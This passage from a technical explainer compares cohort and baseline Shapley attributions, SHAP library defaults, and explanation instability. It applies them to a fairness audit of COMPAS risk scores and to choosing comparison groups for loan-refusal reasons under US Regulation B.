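A feature now gets credit for moving the cohort's average away from the overall average in either direction. It can still get a negative share if it moves the cohort's average back towards the overall average. The woman with a low fare has an above-average prediction because of her sex, and her fare pulls it down towards the average, so her fare's squared share is −0.020.

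Mase and colleagues report that squaring reverses the sign of every feature's share for passengers with below-average predictions. This is always true if each feature adds the same amount whatever order the features are added in, because a feature's squared share is then its ordinary share multiplied by the passenger's total, which is negative for these passengers. Otherwise there are exceptions, such as the man with a high fare, whose total is negative but whose fare has a positive share both before and after squaring.

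Squared cohort values are useful because, with exact matching, the average of v(u) over all passengers is the variance in the predictions explained by the features in u. Applying the Shapley formula to that variance gives the *Shapley effects*, which Song, Nelson and Staum studied in 2016. These effects come from global sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs make a model's output vary. Because Shapley values are additive, the average of the squared cohort shares equals the Shapley effects, so the shares divide a measure for the whole ship among its passengers. On the Titanic data, sex has the largest Shapley effect, followed by class and fare.

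### Why the all-baselines figures nearly double

Mase and colleagues also squared the baseline values and averaged them over all passengers. The resulting importance was nearly twice as large under all-baselines Shapley as under cohort Shapley. A short derivation shows that most of this difference is unrelated to the passengers.

Let f_t be the prediction for the target, f_i the prediction for passenger i, m the average prediction and V the variance of the predictions. The squared all-baselines total for one target is the average of (f_t − f_i)² over every passenger i.

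1. Write f_t − f_i as (f_t − m) − (f_i − m).
2. Squaring this gives (f_t − m)² − 2(f_t − m)(f_i − m) + (f_i − m)².
3. Average over i. The middle term disappears, because differences from an average sum to zero, and the last term becomes V.

So the average of (f_t − f_i)² over i equals (f_t − m)² + V.

Cohort Shapley divides only the (f_t − m)² part, as long as the fully refined cohort's average equals the target's prediction. For a passenger whose prediction is exactly average, the squared cohort total is zero, but the squared all-baselines total is V, because the passenger's prediction still differs from most of the others.

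The average of (f_t − m)² over all targets is also V, so the all-baselines total is 2V and the cohort total is V. With the average passenger as baseline, the total is V plus the squared difference between m and the baseline's prediction.

| Squared shares, averaged over the ten invented passengers | Sex | Fare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average passenger | 0.102 | 0.019 | 0.121 |
| Every passenger | 0.205 | 0.036 | 0.242 |
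| Cohorts | 0.088 | 0.033 | 0.121 |

The derivation fixes only the totals, so the shares of individual features can change by different factors. Switching from cohorts to every passenger as baseline multiplies the share of sex by 2.3 and that of fare by only 1.1. The shares are better compared as percentages of their totals. Sex accounts for 84 per cent with the average passenger as baseline, 85 per cent with every passenger as baseline and 73 per cent with cohorts.

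The real data show a similar difference between features. Compared with the Shapley effects, the average-passenger baseline overestimates the importance of class and sex and underestimates that of the two family counts. Mase and colleagues report that all-baselines Shapley does this even more. The word "overestimates" assumes that the Shapley effects are the right standard. They are the right standard for finding which features account for the variation among actual passengers, but, like cohort Shapley, they give credit to related features.

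### What the SHAP library computes

Most people who calculate Shapley values for a model use the SHAP library, so the reference they get often depends on its settings. Its kernel explainer, which works with any model, simulates a missing feature by replacing it with the values in a *background dataset* that the user supplies, according to the SHAP documentation. One background row gives baseline Shapley, and the whole training set gives all-baselines Shapley. For larger problems, the documentation suggests using a single row or a summary of the data.

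Since version 0.47, the kernel explainer has by default selected ten features for each explanation. This can also mislead readers when there are more than ten features, since a zero may mean only that the explainer didn't select that feature.

By default, SHAP's tree explainer uses the interventional method if the user supplies a background dataset, for which SHAP recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Without one, it averages over each tree's leaves, as described for the Boston model. Adding or leaving out this argument can therefore change the value function. By default, the tree explainer also explains the model's raw output, which for an XGBoost classifier is the log odds and not the probability.

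Another part of the SHAP library prepares background data for tables of features, and by default it cuts any dataset of more than 100 rows down to 100. A user who passes in all 1,045 passengers therefore gets an average over 100 of them, unless they raise the limit.

The library also has a function called "cohorts", which, according to the SHAP documentation, splits existing explanations into groups using either a decision tree or labels the user provides. One could use it to compare the explanations for men and women, for example. It doesn't calculate cohort Shapley, and the grouping doesn't change anyone's shares.

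### How much a sample of baselines changes the answer

Using a random sample of baselines adds error. For the invented woman with a high fare, every male baseline gives sex a share of 0.612 and every female baseline gives it 0, so the average share for sex is 0.612 times the proportion of men among the baselines. If 60 per cent of a large passenger list were men, a random sample of 100 would typically contain between 55 and 65 men, and the average share would fall between about 0.34 and 0.40. The error hardly matters when sex has a much larger share than fare, but it could reverse the order of two features with similar shares.

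In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They measured the effect of training by retraining the model with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. For the effect of the explainer, they kept the trained model fixed and drew five different backgrounds of 100 rows. They then compared every pair of runs for each case.

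They tested five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four data sets. The table shows how often two runs disagreed on the three most important features when the neural network, an FT-Transformer, stayed fixed and the backgrounds were drawn at random. The diabetes data set here is not the one Sundararajan and Najmi used.

| Data | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes |
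|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Even the top feature differed in 43 per cent of pairs of runs on Give Me Some Credit, which concerns borrowers who fall seriously behind on payments, but in only 4 per cent on German Credit and 6 per cent on Diabetes. The shares themselves changed little. In almost every pair, across the data sets and models, they differed by no more than a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues built from random attributions. Many of the changes in rank may therefore be swaps between features with similar shares, which matter mainly to people who read an explanation as a ranked list.

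The model gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 94 per cent probability of being a bad credit risk. In one run, the main reasons were the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history. This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

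Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the background on the two small data sets, while the explainer caused more on the two large ones. Increasing the size of the background helps show how much of the explainer's variation comes from the sample. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement over the top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. On Diabetes, using the entire training set as the background reduced it to zero after rounding. On German Credit, about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs still disagreed for the neural networks with the full background under most sampling methods. A second source of randomness remained because the explainer evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features. Hwang and colleagues caution that their design does not fully separate these two sources.

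Larger backgrounds take longer to compute. One set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. An alternative is k-means clustering, which groups similar rows and uses one representative for each group. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the results often differed from those with the full background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than the random benchmark in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for random samples. Clustering gives stable results because each run compares the borrower with nearly the same reference, but that reference consists of cluster representatives instead of the borrowers in the data.

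## The COMPAS risk scores: importance for a feature the model never received

The analyst could run the models in the earlier cases on any input, but can't do this with the COMPAS risk tool, whose formula is secret. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed the tool to estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and several US states have used it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica published the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with records of who was arrested again within two years. They reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, although race was not one of its inputs.

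Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, used these records to measure how much race matters to the scores, and they refined the analysis in their 2023 paper. Baseline Shapley could not have done this, because it has to run the model on hybrid points and nobody outside the company can. Even with access, it would give race zero importance, as it does every feature the model doesn't use. It would also give race zero importance for a lender that refused everyone from mostly Black neighbourhoods, as long as race itself was not an input.

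Because the COMPAS algorithm is secret, one option is to train a substitute model to imitate its scores and then explain the substitute. But if the substitute's inputs include race, it may use race to make up for inputs that only COMPAS receives. Cohort Shapley needs only a list of defendants with their features and scores, and the list can include features that COMPAS never received.

### Five features and five outcomes

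COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. According to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Mase and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. They kept the 5,278 Black and White defendants among the 6,172 in the data and required exact matches on five features:

- race
- gender
- age: under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45
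- number of prior arrests: 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, or more than 10
- whether the current charge was a felony

Cohort Shapley can average any number recorded for each defendant, so the analysis covered the prediction (1 or 0), actual reoffending (1 or 0) and the *residual*, which is actual reoffending minus the prediction. The residual is −1 for a false positive (someone predicted to reoffend who did not), 1 for a false negative (someone who reoffended despite a low score) and 0 for a correct prediction. The analysis also covered the two kinds of error separately.

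| Outcome | Average share of race, Black defendants | Average share of race, White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.067 | −0.101 |
| Actual reoffending | 0.032 | −0.048 |
| Residual | −0.036 | 0.054 |
| False positive | 0.022 | −0.033 |
| False negative | −0.014 | 0.021 |

Shapley values are additive, so for each defendant, a feature's share for the residual equals its share for reoffending minus its share for the prediction. For Black defendants, race's average share is 6.7 percentage points for the prediction but only 3.2 for recorded reoffending. By this measure, Black defendants reoffend less than predicted and White defendants reoffend more. The figures for White defendants are larger in magnitude because each feature's shares average to zero over all defendants and White defendants are the smaller group.

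Race's share of the prediction was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant. For the error measures, the sign was reversed in a few cases. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a Black woman and a White woman, both under 25, charged with felonies and with four to six prior arrests.

The shares for the residual also differ by gender:

| Average share for the residual | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
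|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.058 | 0.042 | −0.037 | −0.031 |
| Gender | 0.023 | −0.082 | 0.018 | −0.083 |

Across both races, gender's share is −0.082 for women and 0.020 for men, so gender affects women's residuals more than race affects those of either racial group. The two effects also have different sources. Gender barely changes women's average prediction, with a share of −0.002, but it lowers their recorded reoffending by 0.085, so women receive more false positives.

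### The raw averages

A simpler analysis would compare the two groups' average residuals. Mase and colleagues report averages of −0.035 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants, almost exactly the shares attributed to race. This suggests that the other four features explain almost none of the difference, but the reported averages do not fit the reported shares.

With exact matching, a group's average shares for all five features must add up to the group's average residual minus the overall average residual. The 2021 shares add up to −0.044 for Black defendants and 0.069 for White defendants, so the two groups' average residuals must differ by about 0.113. The reported averages differ by 0.089, and rounding cannot explain the gap. These reported averages match the 2021 shares of race to three decimal places, so someone may have copied the race shares by mistake.

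If the shares are right, race accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.113. Age accounts for 0.013 and prior arrests for 0.011, while the contributions of the charge and gender nearly cancel each other out.

### How much could be chance

Mase and colleagues used the Bayesian bootstrap, a method Donald Rubin published in 1981, to see how much the results depend on which defendants happened to be in the data.

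1. Give each defendant a random positive weight from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.
2. Recalculate every cohort average with these weights, and then the Shapley values.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and look at the spread of the results.

The ordinary bootstrap resamples the defendants with replacement, so it can leave some out, including the target. The Bayesian bootstrap never removes anyone entirely, so no cohort becomes empty and the method also works for individuals.

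Race's average share of the residual stayed clearly below zero for Black defendants and above zero for White defendants, including within each gender. Individual results were less certain. Mase and colleagues show the spread for defendant 2999, the Black defendant with the most negative share for race, but they chose this defendant for that extreme value and did not correct for that selection. The spread also reflects only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the data lacked an important feature or recorded arrests unfairly.

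### Changing who is in the grand cohort

The false positive figures above are averages over everyone, including people who reoffended and so could not be false positives. The usual *false positive rate* counts only people who did not reoffend. To study it, Mase and colleagues removed everyone who reoffended from the data and applied cohort Shapley to the predictions for the rest. The shares attributed to race then separated clearly by group and showed a stronger disadvantage for Black defendants.

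An invented example shows why the answer changes. There are 100 Black and 100 White defendants, and race is the only feature.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, predicted to | 30 | 24 |
| Reoffended, not predicted to | 20 | 16 |
| Did not reoffend, predicted to | 20 | 16 |
| Did not reoffend, not predicted to | 30 | 44 |

With one feature, the share of race is the group's average minus the average of everyone in the comparison.

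| Who is compared | What is averaged | Share of race, Black | Share of race, White |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | Prediction | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| All 200 | Residual | 0 | 0 |
| All 200 | False positive | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| The 110 who did not reoffend | Prediction | 0.073 | −0.061 |
| The 90 predicted to reoffend | Actual reoffending | 0 | 0 |

The false positive rate is 40 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for White defendants. Over all 200 people, the figures are 20 and 16 per cent. The gap is smaller partly because everyone who reoffended counts as zero and partly because more of the Black defendants reoffended. Restricting the comparison to people who did not reoffend removes both effects.

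The last row reflects the defence of COMPAS against ProPublica. Among people predicted to reoffend, 60 per cent of each group did, so a positive prediction means the same for both. Yet the false positive rates differ. This has to happen when the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions catch the same proportion of reoffenders in each. More generally, Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that

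false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

where p is the proportion who reoffend and PPV is the proportion of positive predictions that prove correct. If p differs between groups and PPV does not, the two error rates cannot both be equal, except in trivial cases such as perfect prediction. Cohort Shapley can measure either kind of unfairness, but someone has to choose which people to compare before it can start.

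### A rule that uses only age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that ProPublica misread the scores. ProPublica had found an effect of race after adjusting for age and criminal history, but its regression assumed that scores changed with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age followed a bent line. They assumed that people on this line had no other risk factors, so they treated the line as the contribution of age and subtracted it from everyone's score.

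They then trained four kinds of model to predict what remained, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, for example from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, but concede that they cannot verify their assumptions. The tool draws on 137 items, many of which are questionnaire answers that are not public.

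The simplest rule tested predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for White defendants. These gaps were larger for COMPAS. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants, so a rule based on youth affects the groups differently.

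A rule of this kind can also produce the pattern Mase and colleagues found. Suppose 60 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 White defendants are under 25. Regardless of race, 60 per cent of the younger defendants reoffend and 40 per cent of the older ones do. The rule predicts that all the younger defendants will reoffend and none of the older ones will.

| Features listed | Share of race for the prediction (Black / White) | Share of race for the residual (Black / White) |
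|---|---|---|
| Race and age | 0.05 / −0.05 | −0.04 / 0.04 |
| Race only | 0.10 / −0.10 | −0.08 / 0.08 |

For every Black defendant, race gets a positive share of the prediction and a negative share of the residual, as in the real averages. Race gets this credit through its association with age, as zoning did through its association with LSTAT in the Boston data, and only in orderings where race is added before age. The residual is affected because the rule turns a moderate difference in risk into a definite yes or no, so it overpredicts reoffending among the young and underpredicts it among the old.

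In the second row, leaving out a feature doubles race's share. Broad categories can have a similar effect. The real analysis puts everyone from 25 to 45 in one age group, so race may receive credit for age differences within that group.

Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, and they warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of an effect. Their nonzero shares for race are compatible with the claim that COMPAS depends only weakly on race beyond age and criminal history. The most useful cohort measure for testing that claim would be the change when race is added last, which compares people who already match on the other four features. The Shapley value averages this change with the changes from all the other orders. Even if age explained a difference, that would not settle whether using age is fair, a question that Rudin and colleagues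 raise and leave open.

*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applied a different measure of influence to data on 7,214 defendants and also found that race influenced the gap between the score and actual reoffending. It found that age and prior offences influenced the score itself, while race and gender hardly did.

A share of zero also doesn't prove that a model is fair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives a counterexample in which the model uses only x₁ and the protected feature is the square of x₁. Suppose x₁ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the model outputs x₁. People with a protected value of 1 get predictions of −1 or 1, and the others get 0. The average prediction is 0 in both groups, so cohort Shapley gives the protected feature a share of zero. Baseline Shapley does too. But a cut-off at 0.5 would select half of the people with a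 protected value of 1 and nobody else.

### When the data also contain a proxy for race

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise a further objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They show that listing a proxy beside a protected feature changes the result of an audit, even though the model and its predictions stay the same. The two features split the credit, as the copied features did in the diabetes section, but they don't simply get half each.

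Suppose the features are race and age, and an auditor adds a neighbourhood code that matches race perfectly. Knowing either race or the code is then as informative as knowing both, so race gets credit only in orders where it joins before the code. Race comes first in two of the six orders, and in one more it follows age and precedes the code. Its share changes as follows:

- without the code: 1/2 × (change when race joins first) + 1/2 × (change when race follows age)
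- with the code: 1/3 × (change when race joins first) + 1/6 × (change when race follows age)

Suppose the average prediction is 0.40 over everyone, 0.50 over people of the same race as a particular defendant, 0.60 over people of the same age as the defendant, and 0.80 over people who match the defendant on both.

| Features listed | Race | Neighbourhood code | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and age | 0.150 | – | 0.250 |
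| Race, code and age | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.267 |

Race's share falls by more than half. The two shares add up to less than the original 0.150 because age has gained some of the credit. In the formulas, the code removes a third of race's credit for joining first and two-thirds of its credit for joining after age. The credit for joining after age matters more to an auditor because it reflects differences between people of the same age.

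Mase and colleagues concede that listing both features could make the protected one look less important than it is. The five COMPAS features include no near-copy of race, so race is unlikely to lose as much importance there, though age and prior arrests may still reduce it somewhat. An auditor could leave the code out or treat it and race as a single feature, and either choice restores the 0.150. In 2019, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed a third option, using only orders in which causes join before their effects. If race must join before the code and the three remaining orders count equally, the code's importance is zero and race's is 0.133. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on what the auditor assumes about causes.

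Baseline Shapley avoids this dilution, but it would also give race zero importance if the model used neither feature. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two families a "catch-22", and they count having to choose which features to list as one of the drawbacks of conditional methods.

Proxies cause another problem when auditors retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that, if an unprotected feature is closely related to a proxy for a protected feature and about equally important, a SHAP audit of a single trained model flags the proxy about half the time, depending on the random seed used in training. The paper suggests training many models and combining their explanations. The problem matters for judging a method of building models, but a court using COMPAS has one fixed tool, and an audit of that tool has to explain its scores as they are.

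### Objections to both methods

Kumar and colleagues also raise problems that remain when all features are independent and cohort and all-baselines Shapley agree. One involves models that multiply their inputs. If two independent features each average zero and the model outputs their product, the average prediction stays at zero until both are known. A target with values of 1 and 10 has a prediction of 10, and each feature gets 5. The shares would be the same if both values were √10. An equal split is reasonable if neither feature can change the average prediction alone, but it does not show that one value was ten times the other.

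They also show that a positive share is a poor guide to what to change. Take a model with one feature, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0. A person at x = 1 has a prediction of 2, so the feature gets a share of 2. This is the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it, even though the person might try to raise x further because it is above average and has a positive share.

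Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of how people use these numbers. In one, by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output yet relied on it when deciding whether a model was ready to use. In another, a project team approved a model because its important features matched their expectations. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance and should be limited to narrow uses with a clear interpretation. The COMPAS analysis partly meets that standard. A share of −0.036 is clearly defined as an average change in the residual when race is revealed, but it would be wrong to read it as the effect of being Black on the score.

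*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) ties the calculation more closely to a stated definition of fairness. It first tests whether a fairness criterion holds, using groups such as men and women as the players, and then attributes any disparity to particular features.

### What the Broward County records can support

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year file included too many people who reoffended, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because these are calculated separately for people who did and did not reoffend. It has more effect on the average residual over all defendants, which the extra reoffenders raise. The shares attributed to race could also change if the mistake affected one group more than the other.

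A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, and not everyone who commits a crime gets arrested. If the police were more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, those defendants' true reoffending would be lower than recorded, and the scores would overstate their risk by more than the residuals suggest. Prior arrests would have the same bias, so matching on them would not make two defendants truly alike. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists similar concerns from Bao and colleagues, who also question how officials recorded race.

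*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the records do not clearly show who was released before trial. It also reports advice not to use the data to demonstrate new fairness methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate on criminal justice. Mase and colleagues agree that the data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS. They used the data to allow comparison with the many earlier studies that had used them. They also had no data for checking whether human judges would have been fairer.

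## A refused loan applicant: choosing whom to compare with

Removing the reoffenders from the COMPAS data changed the size of race's share. For a refused loan applicant, changing the comparison group can also change which feature ranks first. Lenders have traditionally used scorecards, which give an applicant points for each feature and add them up. In the invented example below, the pass mark is 92 and the applicant scores 60. "Credit use" is the fraction of her available credit that she has borrowed.

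| | Payment history | Credit use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 22 | 28 | 95 |
| Average of those just above the pass mark | 38 | 26 | 31 | 95 |
| Applicant minus all applicants | −15 | −12 | −8 | −35 |
| Applicant minus those just above the pass mark | −8 | −16 | −11 | −35 |

Compared with all applicants, the refused applicant lost the most points on payment history. Compared with people who only just passed, she lost the most on credit use, and payment history ranks last. Her record, the scorecard and the total gap are the same in both comparisons. The people who only just passed tend to have weaker payment histories than the average applicant and make up for it on other features, so her payment history stands out less among them.

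### Why these gaps are baseline Shapley values

A scorecard adds up its points, so switching payment history from 45 points to the applicant's 30 lowers the total by 15, whatever order the features are switched in. The Shapley value of payment history is therefore −15, and each other feature's value is likewise the gap between the applicant's points and the group's average. No member of the group needs to have exactly 45, 22 and 28 points, because using each member as the baseline in turn and averaging the Shapley values gives the same result.

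Using the group's average feature values as a single baseline can give a different answer from averaging the comparisons with each member. Suppose the group has two applicants. One has borrowed none of her available credit and gets 40 points for credit use, while the other has borrowed all of it and gets 4. Their average is 22 points, 12 more than the refused applicant's 10. But the scorecard might give 30 points for borrowing half, which would make the gap 20 points.

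### What US rules accept

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to select reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or below the average of all applicants. These are the two comparisons in the table. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

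A lender using this scorecard could therefore name either payment history or credit use as the main reason. The notice could list all three factors, but the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. On a scorecard with twenty factors, the comparison group can thus determine which ones she is told about. The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it doesn't have to reveal the comparison group either.

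The commentary is stricter about which factors may appear. If a lender bases a refusal on a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

Recent changes to the rules have mostly concerned matters other than how lenders select their reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that in May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of which dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circulars are guidance, and withdrawing them did not remove the commentary. In April 2026 the bureau issued a final rule amending Regulation B itself. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects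 test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for particular groups. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes a second final rule, on small business lending. These summaries mention no change to how lenders select reasons.

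### A method that can name a factor nobody scored

The rule about scored factors is a serious obstacle to using cohort Shapley for refusal notices. Suppose the applicant rents her home, the scorecard doesn't include housing, and half of all applicants rent. Renters average 85 points and owners 105, because renters tend to have shorter credit histories. Narrowing the cohort to renters therefore lowers the average from 95 to 85. If housing is one of four features on the list, it is added first in a quarter of the possible orders, and those orders alone contribute −2.5 points to its share. A notice that gave "housing" as a reason would name a factor that the scorecard doesn't use.

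Deleting housing from the finished list would not fix the ranking, because housing may have received credit that belonged to length of history. A principal reason could then be missing from the top four, which the commentary also forbids. Excluding housing before the calculation is better, but the scored factors still share credit with one another, so a factor worth at most two points could rank high if it were a good predictor of factors worth forty.

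Baseline Shapley assigns zero to factors that were not scored, so a lender using it avoids naming them as reasons for the refusal. To comply, the lender must still choose a suitable comparison group.

The removal of the effects test matters more for another use of cohort Shapley, auditing for unequal results. An auditor who finds that the method attributes part of the scores to race, as in the COMPAS analysis, has evidence about such results. Under the amended Regulation B, unequal results without intent are no longer a ground for liability, although the audit may still interest the lender or matter under other laws.

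### Features the applicant cannot change

A refused applicant may care more about what she could do next than about why she was refused. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that in this case the baseline should match the applicant on every feature she can't change. The explanation then leaves out her age and covers only features she can change, such as whether she has a high school diploma.

The proof that the fixed features get zero takes three steps.

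1. Let i be a feature on which the applicant and the baseline have the same value, and let u be any subset of the other features.
2. The inputs for v(u) and v(u ∪ {i}) can differ only in feature i. The first takes its value from the baseline and the second takes it from the applicant. Those values are equal, so the two inputs are identical and v(u ∪ {i}) = v(u).
3. The Shapley value of i is an average of the differences v(u ∪ {i}) − v(u). Each of them is zero, so the average is zero.

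This holds for any model, even one that relies heavily on feature i. Cohort Shapley has the same property if everyone in the data is similar to the target on feature i, because refining on i then removes nobody from the cohort.

A baseline matched to the applicant on one feature should still pass. She can lengthen her credit history only by waiting, so suppose the lender replaces the baseline's 31 points for length of history with her 20. The baseline then has 38, 26 and 20 points, or 84 in total, which is below the pass mark, so she would be compared with someone the lender would also refuse. A better baseline is a person who passed despite a short history, for example with 44, 31 and 20 points. The shares are then −14, −21 and 0, and the total is again −35.

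A fixed feature can still affect the shares of the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates credit records in which the effect of borrowing depends on how old a person's credit file is. For an established file with no serious missed payments, increasing credit use from 10 to 30 per cent raises the log odds of default by 0.60. For a very new file, the same increase lowers them by 0.08. Both figures come from putting these values into the paper's formula with everything else held fixed. If the baseline has the same file age as the applicant, the share of credit use describes the effect of borrowing for a file like hers.

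This advice can also conflict with Regulation B. The regulation's commentary requires a lender to disclose a factor that leads to automatic refusal, such as the applicant being a minor. If the baseline applicant is also a minor, age would get a share of zero, which would hide the actual reason for the refusal. Matching on unchangeable features is therefore better suited to advice on a future application than to the legal notice for the present one.

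### Comparing her with similar people who passed

A gradient-boosted model, like the one for the Boston houses, does not give each factor its own points, so a lender can't look up the average score for a factor. Sudjianto and Burakov use baseline Shapley instead. In their simulation, the lender declines the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They compare each declined applicant with 50 approved applicants whose log odds are within 0.3 of the cut-off, then average each factor's share over the 50 comparisons.

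Sudjianto and Burakov also switch related fields together. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so switching only one of the three could produce a person with a balance of $2,000, a limit of $10,000 and 90 per cent credit use. They treat the three fields as one player, which prevents this, but they do not check whether combinations across the six groups of fields are plausible. With six players, each comparison requires 64 runs of the model. If revolving credit, the group that contains these three fields, receives a large share, the lender cannot tell from that share alone whether to cite a high balance, a low limit or high credit use.

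One comparison group is a random sample of 50 people from the band. The other is the 50 people in the band most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees put them in the same leaf as the applicant.

One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and had borrowed 53 per cent of her available credit. When she was compared with the broad sample, delinquency had the largest share of the attribution. Revolving credit use had the largest share when the comparison was with approved applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers, who used 27 per cent of their credit on average. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the Shapley formula does not determine which sample to use.

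As with the change in the scorecard, the applicant's weakness looks smaller because the reference group shares it. It is reasonable to ask what distinguishes her from people with a similar past who got credit. But comparing her with everyone just above the pass mark gives a different main reason, so it is hard to call the two results "substantially similar". A lender that used the narrower comparison for a notice would have to defend that choice, perhaps by showing that the reasons agree with one of the two accepted methods for most applicants.

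An even more similar comparison is a *counterfactual* baseline, an altered version of the applicant that the model would accept. On the scorecard, one such baseline keeps her 30 points for payment history and 20 for length of history but raises credit use from 10 points to 42, for a total of exactly 92. By the proof above, the two unchanged features get zero, and credit use gets −32.

Another counterfactual raises payment history to 46 points and credit use to 26, which also gives 92. The shares are then −16, −16 and 0. Both baselines pass by the narrowest margin, but one explanation has a single reason and the other has two equal ones. Whoever builds the baseline must decide which changes count as small or easy. Points are a poor measure of this because gaining 16 points for payment history might take years of punctual payments, while gaining 16 for credit use might take one repayment. An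 average over several counterfactuals would depend less on any one of them, but it would still depend on the method used to generate them.

### Choosing a group and conditioning on a feature

Restricting the comparison to people who passed is different from the conditioning in cohort Shapley, though both select some cases and ignore others. The restriction is made once, before the calculation, and applies to every subset of features, whereas conditioning selects different cases for each subset during the calculation. An analyst can use either one alone or combine them, as in the audit of race among defendants who did not reoffend.

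The scorecard shows how different the results can be. Suppose four people just above the pass mark have these points:

| | Payment history | Credit use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 95 |
| Person 2 | 46 | 22 | 27 | 95 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 95 |
| Person 4 | 46 | 20 | 29 | 95 |

Their averages are 38, 26 and 31, as before, so baseline Shapley with these four as baselines gives −8, −16 and −11. Cohort Shapley requires the applicant to be in the data too, so the full group has five members and an average of 88. Two of the four match her on payment history, and none match her on the other two features.

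| Method | Payment history | Credit use | Length of history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four baselines | −8 | −16 | −11 | −35 |
| Cohorts from the four and the applicant | −1.6 | −13.2 | −13.2 | −28 |
| Cohorts with 1,000 copies of each of the four | 0.0 | −17.5 | −17.5 | −35 |

In the large group, payment history gets almost none of the gap, although her 30 points for it are 8 below the group's average. Everyone in the group has 95 points in total, so those with a weak payment history did better on the other features. Learning that someone has a weak payment history therefore does not change the expected total. Credit use and length of history share nearly the whole gap because either one is enough to identify her.

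Selecting people by their total score created this relationship between the features. Payment history and credit use would be related among people with nearly equal totals even if the two features were independent among all applicants. So if a lender wants to compare her with people who just passed, conditioning within that group is a poor way to find where she lost points.

Conditioning is useful for a different purpose, measuring how much a fact adds to what the lender already knows. Sudjianto and Burakov study this with *conditional weight of evidence*, the change in the log odds of default when the lender learns one group of fields after all the others. Suppose that among people who match an applicant on everything except revolving credit, 10 per cent default, and that the risk is 20 per cent once the lender also knows her revolving credit. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25,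 so the weight of evidence is ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

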